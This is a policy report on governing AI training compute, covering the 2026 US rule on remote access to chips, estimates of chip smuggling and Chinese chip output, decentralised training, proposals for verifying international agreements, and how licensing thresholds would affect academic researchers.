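The Megaspeed case pushed the rule forward. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia and rents computing power to Chinese customers. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal, or about 120,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each. American officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the rule appeared within days.

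Reports about Megaspeed often conflate smuggling chips into China with renting them to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere. Moving restricted chips into China without a licence has been illegal since 2022, and the allegation that Megaspeed did so remains unproven. Until November, many lawyers considered it legal to rent chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies. The new customer checks deal mainly with renting. They might also expose smuggling, since a data centre whose chips have gone to China would struggle to show who was using them, but an operator willing to smuggle could also invent customers.

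BIS seems to have lacked the will to act against Megaspeed more than it lacked information. The Commerce Department had not put the company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to it. According to Global News, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Better customer records wouldn't have changed that concern. On the day the rule came out, Trump was also leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The same considerations will apply when BIS decides on licences.

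BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual attribution. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS now has to administer a rule that others wrote, and it will review each application individually. Depending on whether they support the rule, officials could refuse nearly every application or weaken the rule by granting licences generously, and applicants would struggle to tell which to expect.

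When terms are undefined, companies also need an agency that answers their questions. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS a week before the rule came out, found that the Commerce Department was emphasising enforcement of export controls while engaging less with industry. Large companies can hire lawyers to guess what "significant volume" means, but a Malaysian operator with two data centres may turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers well below the limit. BIS may see this as success, even though the operator would be refusing customers out of fear of the rule rather than because of anything it had found out about them.

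BIS has some independent sources of information. Suppliers' monthly reports on American-owned sites in the five countries will contain detailed product information, and the government has reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments. Both help to show where chips are, but BIS still depends on data centres' own records to learn who is using them. To find false records, it would have to inspect sites or compare the records with bills and network logs. The rule gives officials no new technical means of detecting false records.

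Claims about what Chinese developers have trained are even less certain. Singh reported that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The United States bars exports of these chips to China. If DePue is right, the developers might have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones. The new limit on rentals would affect only rented chips, so proof that a developer trained on Blackwell chips wouldn't show that the rule could have prevented it.

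### Who pays and who objects

The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before a rule on remote access arrived, so they evidently thought it would matter. Signing contracts early gives them little protection, because existing services above the limit also need licences.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that China would take necessary measures to protect its interests. Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, much as Egan and Heim had warned a blanket ban would. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the matter, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia keeps using American software, and the United States can cut off its access,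 which it couldn't do if the developer switched to Chinese chips.

The harm to other countries is clearer than the effect on China. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most, because it gained the most from the region's building boom. An analyst at the brokerage CGS International expects AI investment in Malaysia and Thailand to slow into 2027 while investors wait to see how licensing works. Demand from local companies and governments should support some of the construction.

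BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and it can add countries to the list of five. This pressure may explain why Malaysia announced, only days before the rule came out, that it planned to make data centres disclose their chips and power use. It could give BIS better information than its own staff could gather abroad. It works because these countries have few other sources of advanced chips, and it would weaken if Chinese suppliers could meet their demand.

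### A test of nationality

The rule is the first practical trial of several measures that earlier sections described only as proposals, but it selects customers by nationality. Officials don't have to decide whether a model would be dangerous, and the size of a training run doesn't determine whether it needs a licence.

A provider needs a licence to rent 800 H100s in the Johor data centre to a Chinese shipping company for weather forecasting, because that use isn't a recommender system. An American laboratory could rent all 3,000 chips there to train a model known to be good at designing weapons, and section 744.24 wouldn't require a licence unless the work was for a restricted company. The laboratory's supplier would be asked about ownership, but not about safety tests or how the laboratory protects its models from theft.

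BIS justifies choosing by nationality on security grounds, arguing that companies from these countries could train and run models that support foreign armed forces and intelligence services, for example in designing weapons or planning cyberattacks. The owner's nationality is relevant evidence of who will control a model, and an official can look it up before training starts. But it has little bearing on whether a model might help terrorists or escape its developer's control, two of the dangers that proposals for licensing training runs are meant to address.

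Whether the rule applies also depends on where the chips are, regardless of the danger. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, and National Law Review notes that chips installed in the United States have never been exported. A Chinese company that was denied access to 900 H100s in Johor could therefore seek to rent the same number in Texas without triggering the rule. The Straits Times describes this as a loophole. One argument for tolerating it is that American officials can inspect a site in Texas and order a provider there to preserve its records. But the draft rule that would have made American providers identify foreign customers never took effect, so BIS might not learn of the rental.

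A fall in Chinese rentals also cannot prove that BIS has limited Chinese developers' access to compute. The developers might have moved to American data centres, split their orders among unlinked sites below the limit, or bought smuggled chips. To tell these apart from a real reduction, researchers would need figures for all four, and the companies involved have good reasons to keep most of them secret.

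BIS will be able to measure how well the procedure works from its own files, which should show how often data centres can't identify their customers' owners, how long officials take to check an application, and what share of applications they refuse. The deadline for existing services will also show, by 17 February 2027, whether officials can handle many applications at once. Anyone designing a licence for training runs would want those numbers, but most licensing information is confidential under the export control act, so BIS would have to choose to publish them.

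## Training beyond the reach of the rule

Even if BIS enforced its rule perfectly, or Congress required a licence for every large training run in the United States, some developers could still train on chips that American officials don't control. They could use smuggled or Chinese-made chips, move to a country without the rule, or train over the internet on many small groups of chips.

### Smuggled chips

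The estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents given earlier comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the number in two ways. The first method counts chips as they leave legal trade. It adds up cases from indictments and news investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allows for false or exaggerated allegations. It then assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public, with 25% as the middle guess, which gives about 530,000. The second method counts chips as dealers sell them in China. It multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import their own, which gives about 700,000.

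Two cases make up nine tenths of the known total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate.

Other estimates are similar, but they share some of the same methods. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Epoch AI's count of sales follows CNAS's approach. Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference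 would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's ratio of price to computing power. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

Smuggled chips are useful for a large training run only if one developer can gather enough of them. Selling the chips breaks no Chinese law, and dealers told reporters in 2024 about orders for 200 or 300 chips and one for 2,000. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 2,000 H100s would take almost five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and four years to reach 10^26. But a buyer with a tenth of the estimated total of smuggled chips could perform 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

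### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Their combined rated computing power equals that of 880,000 H100s, which is slightly more than New Carlisle's and less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship in the same year.

Epoch AI based this estimate on memory supplies, because a shortage of fast memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. About 750,000 of the chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in large quantities, and 240,000 use fast memory made in China. The other third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made fast memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

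The nominal figure also overstates how useful the chips are for training. Huawei designed the version with slower memory for one stage of inference, and its software uses chips less fully than Nvidia's does. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them. Even so, a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, running at 20% of its peak speed, could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The United States can slow the growth of that capacity through its controls on memory and chip-making machines, but it can't stop such a training run by refusing a licence.

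### Moving to another country

A developer that can't get a licence at home could rent chips abroad, as many Chinese companies have done, or build a cluster in another country. This report's example, a 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations, takes about 82,000 H100-equivalents, or a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity. A cluster that size would cost almost $4 billion to build and need about 104 megawatts to run. Many countries can supply that much power, and Malaysia's data centres already have 1.4 gigawatts. Any of the five leading developers could probably raise the money, but most start-ups couldn't.

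Renting for the 90 days would cost about $318 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. About 18% of AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If the share for rent in those countries matches the worldwide share, the developer would need about one in 20 of the rentable chips there. Other customers already have contracts for many of these chips, so the developer would have to outbid someone. American cloud companies own some of them, and Congress could require those companies to follow an American rule abroad.

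The United States has more control over relocation than any other country because most advanced chips outside China are American designs. Washington can attach conditions to the next shipment, as it did in November 2026. Such conditions are more effective than they would be if chip supply were stable. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so a country cut off from new chips soon falls far behind. Britain and France lack this control, so developers could avoid a licensing system in either country by moving to the United States.

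No one knows how many developers would leave. A company that moves its computing abroad still has staff, investors and customers at home, and the government there could apply the rule to all of them.

### Training over ordinary networks

Decentralised training means training one model on groups of chips in different places, joined by ordinary network links. This is difficult because every group needs the same version of the model. Normally, each group uses its share of a batch of data to calculate how to adjust the parameters, and all the groups combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. In a single data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

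Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long decentralized training would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange of adjustments would take about eight days. Training such a model takes about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

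Researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each group of chips trains alone for up to 500 batches before combining its changes with the others', which cuts traffic up to 500-fold. Groups can also round each change from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. A newer version of DiLoCo sends one part of the model while training continues on the others, so the chips spend less time waiting.

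These shortcuts make training less efficient. Using eight groups instead of one with DiLoCo harms the finished model as much as losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as many operations as one data centre to train an equally good model.

Pluralis Research, one of several companies working on decentralised training, splits the model across many machines. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, so a home computer can help train a model too large for its own memory. The method suits bigger models better, because making a model wider increases the computation faster than the data sent between machines.

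Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because the machines that generate attempts need only a fairly recent copy of the model and don't have to calculate adjustments to it. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Together, they did four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model.

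By December 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet were Nous Research's Consilience (40 billion parameters), Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) and a model from Pluralis (8 billion). These runs took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models of the time, such as Grok 4. Covenant AI was at that point training a 72-billion-parameter model on Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found.

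Templar was performing about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, equivalent to 2,250 H100s running at 40% of their peak. That is three times the American limit for rented chips. At that rate, the network would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 129 days but would take three and a half years to reach 10^26.

Epoch AI compares Templar with two much larger networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin mining, to estimate how far the approach could grow. Folding@home volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, and Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment.

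| Network or site | Possible training run |
|---|---|
| Templar in December 2025, for 100 days | 8 × 10^24 operations |
| Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 operations |
| AI chips worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^27 operations |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, for 100 days | 3 × 10^27 operations |

The largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest ordinary runs. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks such growth could continue for three to six more years, but doubts that decentralised networks will match the largest data centres this decade. It expects the main limit to be gathering enough chips, since network speed seems manageable. Bitcoin's size is an optimistic comparison because miners earn money directly from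 their machines. A training network would have to find another way to pay its members, or rely on volunteers as Folding@home did.

### Linked sites that remain visible

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers training over the internet from large cloud companies that link their own data centres. The methods overlap, but the cloud companies' training is much easier to regulate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run split among a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would draw about as much power as San Diego. An authority could find them all, so it would mainly need a rule that treats linked sites as one cluster.

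A developer trying to hide could instead spread 100,000 H100s over 50 rented halls. Each hall would draw about 4 megawatts, too little for outsiders to find reliably. In 90 days the chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If efficiency keeps falling at the rate measured for eight groups, the resulting model would be only as good as one trained in one place with about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Satellites would probably miss such a run, but the developer would have to buy or rent around $3 billion worth of chips, so sales records and customer checks might expose it.

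### Checking where chips are

One way to catch smuggling is to check where chips are. A trusted server sends a message that only a particular chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Johor if the server is near Johor. The check doesn't show who is using the chip, and a disconnected chip can't reply.

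Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In December, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. Nobody has shown publicly that location software works against an owner determined to falsify the results.

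The bill, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming law. Eastland reported in December 2026 (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*) that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The package would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, which might settle some doubts about BIS's power over rentals.

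Reports disagree about what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, describes mandatory location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 doesn't require companies to install tracking or a remote off-switch. The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea's account. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a passage that also accepts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism, and the Commerce Department would choose which mechanism to require.

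Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners can move chips before an expected inspection, and argues that visits should be random or at very short notice. The department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the bill passes this month, chips might not need the mechanism until December 2027, and Nvidia will have shipped millions more by then.

Inspections have had mixed results so far. Nvidia's inventory revealed the apparent gap at Megaspeed. But a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff, and Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

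Congress may also pay informants. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would give a whistleblower 10% to 30% of any fine collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A whistleblower would get at least $10 million from a $100 million fine, enough to tempt many data centre employees to report a missing shipment.

### Agreements between states

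Location checks on American chips would not affect chips made in China or training that a foreign government supports. To limit either, governments would have to agree on common rules and check each other's compliance.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The draft restricts both training runs and the clusters that could perform them. The last column of the table below shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, would take to reach each limit at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

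| Limit on training | Rule in the draft | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | Inspectors must approve larger runs in advance | 18 days |
| 10^23 operations | Ban on larger runs that further train an existing model | 6 months |
| 10^24 operations | Ban on all larger runs, apart from specific exemptions | 5 years |

The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. The last test covers decentralised training over slow connections, though an authority would still have to detect it. The draft also counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, which closes a gap that other thresholds leave for training that uses numbers with fewer bits.

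A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. INTELLECT-1, at 6 × 10^22 operations, would have needed this approval, and DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would have been illegal.

Inspectors would have little time to stop a violation at a big site. The New Carlisle site could perform 10^24 operations in under an hour, so monitoring would have to be continuous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place would let a country that abandoned the agreement start large training runs quickly. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using current AI models.

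The draft also bans some research, because better methods would otherwise make ever smaller clusters dangerous. This is probably the hardest part to accept, since governments would monitor scientists as well as machines. MIRI argues that the halt may need to last decades, and admits that the political will for it doesn't exist. It proposes starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

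*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, focuses more on how rival governments could check compliance with limits than on what the limits should be. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers had described their declared training accurately, that no undeclared work took place at known data centres, and that nobody had a large hidden supply of chips. The proposal covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would not be enough to enforce MIRI's limit of 16.

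Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of evidence. Security features in the chips could record what the chips run. Separate devices could read the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Governments could also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and their own intelligence agencies.

Of these, whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation. Some versions of the chip security features are already common, because they also protect against hackers, but researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of the other technologies. These include a way to show from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, small clusters that both sides trust for rerunning samples of the work, and enclosures that resist tampering. Chip makers would also have to adopt thoroughly vetted designs for the security features in their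 leading chips, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until this work has made substantial progress. If a crisis led governments to negotiate before then, they would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

### The talks between the United States and China

After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by the end of November. They don't commit either side to training limits or inspections. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share methods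 for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at an advisory firm, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the warning channel would first require both governments to make AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most that current relations allow.

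The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and said China had threatened to retaliate against the new chip controls. Washington would need Beijing's consent to inspect Chinese data centres. Each new control makes that consent harder to get but also gives American negotiators something to offer in return.

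### Whether a leaky rule still delays large runs

How long a rule delays a developer depends on how much compute the developer can gather outside the rule. Suppose licensed developers can do the 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations, and their effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the rate calculated earlier for larger runs and better methods combined. A developer with a tenth as many operations would then be about 11 months behind.

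| What an unlicensed developer gathers | Equivalent run in 90 days | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 operations | 4 months |
| A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, at 20% of peak speed | 1.4 × 10^26 operations | 6 months |
| 100,000 H100s in 50 small halls | 1.5 × 10^26 operations | 6 months |
| The Templar network of December 2025 | 7 × 10^24 operations | 21 months |

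If the licensed developers' runs are ten times larger than this, every delay grows by 11 months. The table also assumes that the unlicensed developer learns each new method immediately, so real delays may be longer. Still, a rule is likely to delay a group of volunteers far more than a company with billions of dollars or a government behind it.

A few months may be enough if the purpose is to let officials test the leading models first, but a rule that stops the leaders from training larger models is different, because everyone outside it keeps catching up. If Templar kept growing 20-fold a year while methods improved threefold a year, it would close its gap in about a year, though its network would have to be seven times as powerful as Folding@home was at its peak. Better methods alone would close the gap in about four years. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company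 would catch up about six months into an American halt, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would gain perhaps a couple of years unless other countries joined.

These numbers depend heavily on how many chips a single evader can collect, which is the least certain part of the evidence. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by comparing chip makers' sales with the chips that inspectors find every year. They could also track prices on China's grey market, where Epoch AI says dealers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If that markup rises while typical orders get smaller, smuggled chips are probably getting scarcer. If it falls and dealers start offering tens of thousands of chips at once, the rule is doing little to delay buyers with enough money.

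## What researchers would face, and what they say

Most people who train AI models aren't trying to build a leading one. Whether a licensing rule would affect them depends on its size limit and on whether that limit applies to a training run or to the machine used for it.

### How much compute academics use

A typical academic project uses about four chips. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this was the median for papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. The 229 first authors they surveyed most often reported using one to four. The newest figures come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, in which Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Of the papers from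 2025 that gave a number of chips, 11.7% used nine or more.

These counts are probably too low. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, 46% of the authors had used more chips than their paper stated, in some cases for experiments they left out of it. Many papers in both studies gave no chip count.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions how many chips they could get for one experiment. They could usually get one to eight, for days at a time. Some waited two or three days for their turn, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run a job across several machines. The sample is small, and the team recruited it through social media and word of mouth.

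Average chip counts can mislead because a few researchers have access to far more chips than the rest. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, a 2023 survey that included company researchers, got chip counts from 229 respondents. Of these, 62% had access to fewer than eight chips, while 15 people had access to more than 100 each and accounted for 86% of all the chips reported.

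Now take a laboratory near the top of the academic range, with 64 H100s that it runs for 30 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

64 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 operations

That is about 1/150 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the laboratory would need more than 12 years to reach it. Renting the chips at $1.80 an hour would cost about $83,000. A more ordinary project, using four of Nvidia's older A100 chips for a week, would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/30,000 of the threshold. Even if published papers understated their computing tenfold, hardly any academics would come near the threshold.

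If the limit instead applied to clusters and were set at a few dozen chips, the same laboratory would need permission before it switched its machine on, whatever it planned to run. MIRI's draft treaty, with its limit of 16 H100s, would have this effect.

### Small jobs on large machines

The surveys describe projects, but a cluster limit would apply to machines, which university researchers share. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the National Science Foundation (NSF), describes how researchers submit jobs to a queue and wait for software to assign them chips. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85% of academics had no budget for cloud computing. Customer checks by cloud companies would therefore seldom involve academics, and a rule on clusters would affect them through their universities.

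Some of the shared machines are large. Stanford Data Science lists 248 H100s in its Marlowe cluster. Harvard's Kempner Institute announced an expansion that would give it 808 H100s and H200s, along with some less powerful chips. The University of Texas has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025). State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 7,168 A100s in Perlmutter, a US government machine for scientists.

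| Cluster | Main AI chips | Compared with the American limit of 12,000,000 TPP | Time to 10^25 operations if one job had the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Marlowe | 248 H100s | A third | 3.2 years |
| Harvard, Kempner Institute | 808 H100s and H200s | Slightly above | 1 year |
| Perlmutter | 7,168 A100s | 3 times | 130 days |
| University of Texas at Austin | 4,000 Blackwells, counted as B200s | 12 times | 32 days |

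None of these machines is in a foreign data centre, so the American limit doesn't apply to them. If it applied to everyone, a doctoral student at Harvard would use a licensed machine and one at Stanford would not, though both might use four chips of the same kind. A limit of a few dozen chips would cover all four clusters, and their users would all depend on the computing centre's permit. That might mean one application per university, which is tolerable, but it would be much worse if officials also wanted to approve each job.

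Start-ups that rent chips and adapt an existing model are mostly in the same position as the academics. Groups that train open models from scratch are closer to the thresholds. The Templar network described in the previous section could pass 10^25 operations in about four months. It isn't clear who would apply for a licence for a network whose members come and go.

A limit on cluster size would catch some safety research that a limit on operations would not, because studying a large model takes many chips but few operations. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so storing it at one byte per parameter takes nine H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes per parameter, so a researcher who wants to adjust the whole model, for example to see whether its safety training can be undone, needs about 135 H100s. Training it on a billion tokens would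 take at most 4 × 10^21 operations, about 2,500 times below the EU's threshold.

Some researchers avoid the problem by adjusting only a small part of the model. Others pay to use a company's model over the internet, but the NSF workshop's report notes that this restricts their research because they don't have access to the model itself. For example, they can't examine a model's inner workings through a service that returns only text.

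### The dispute over California's SB 1047

Researchers' largest public argument about a compute-based rule was over the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which did not require a licence. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could sue developers that broke these rules.

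Operators of large clusters also had to assess whether a customer renting enough compute to train a covered model intended to train one. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the final amendments, they also had to be able to shut down the computers such a customer was using. These duties applied to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. None of the machines in the table reaches that threshold. Even with 4-bit operations, the Texas chips reach only about a third of it.

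Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was among the bill's best-known academic opponents. The state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, quotes her warning that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI (CalChamber, 2024). She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might later delete, and that students already had far less data and computing power than large companies.

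The shutdown duty was narrower than this suggests, because in the final text it applied only to models and copies under the developer's control, not to a copy on a student's machine. The laboratory with 64 H100s would also have been at less than a thousandth of the $100 million threshold.

But Li's objection doesn't depend on the law covering academics. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's Llama models more than any others, which they can do because Meta published the parameters. A company that feared liability for what strangers did with its model might stop publishing, and academics would lose their main research material even if the law never covered them. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" and said it could harm safety research, which has relied on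 open models. This seems the strongest academic objection, and it applies equally to a licence that forbids publication.

But many academics supported SB 1047. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 30 doctoral students signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. They wrote that many of them worked with open models daily and valued them for research. They accepted that the bill might make companies more careful about publishing models, but thought this reasonable because nobody can take a published model back.

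The same supporters didn't ask for licences. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, recommended the bill partly because it had no licensing regime and didn't make companies get permission before training. Their letter therefore doesn't show that leading scientists favour compute licences.

ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that a group of start-ups complained that the bill's vague terms would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like" and could lead to tighter laws. The bill would have limited its own extension to smaller models, since a state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation. A start-up that adapted a covered model would have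 become responsible for the result only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $37 million at the prices used earlier.

A licensing law could copy this arrangement. Officials could lower the number of operations as methods improve, while only the legislature could change the minimum spending. Small groups would then know that officials could not extend the rules to them without the legislature. But $100 million buys more computing every year, so the legislature would have to revisit the minimum if officials became worried about cheaper models.

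Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. California's later law, SB 53, imposes no duties on cluster operators.

### Who holds the most capable models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made an objection that a high threshold doesn't answer. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that someone who has a model's parameters, unlike someone who uses it through a company's restricted service, can alter the model for any purpose and use it to build the next one faster. If only licensed companies may train such models, he argues, everyone who wants power will try to steal a model, get a senior job at one of the companies or influence the licensing board, which could become the most powerful group in the world. Lazar,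 Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued earlier, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

The concentration that Howard feared has largely happened without licences. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that universities produced none that Epoch AI could identify. Licensing might make this concentration harder to reverse, but it could also help counter it, since an authority could require a company to let outside researchers examine its model as a condition of approval. Howard would presumably reply that a board close to the industry wouldn't impose such a condition, and nothing in the bills before Congress shows that he is wrong.

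He would regulate use instead. Companies would have to disclose when they connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would protect dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. He reasons that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. The academics who supported SB 1047 replied that this overlooks criminals who ignore rules on use.

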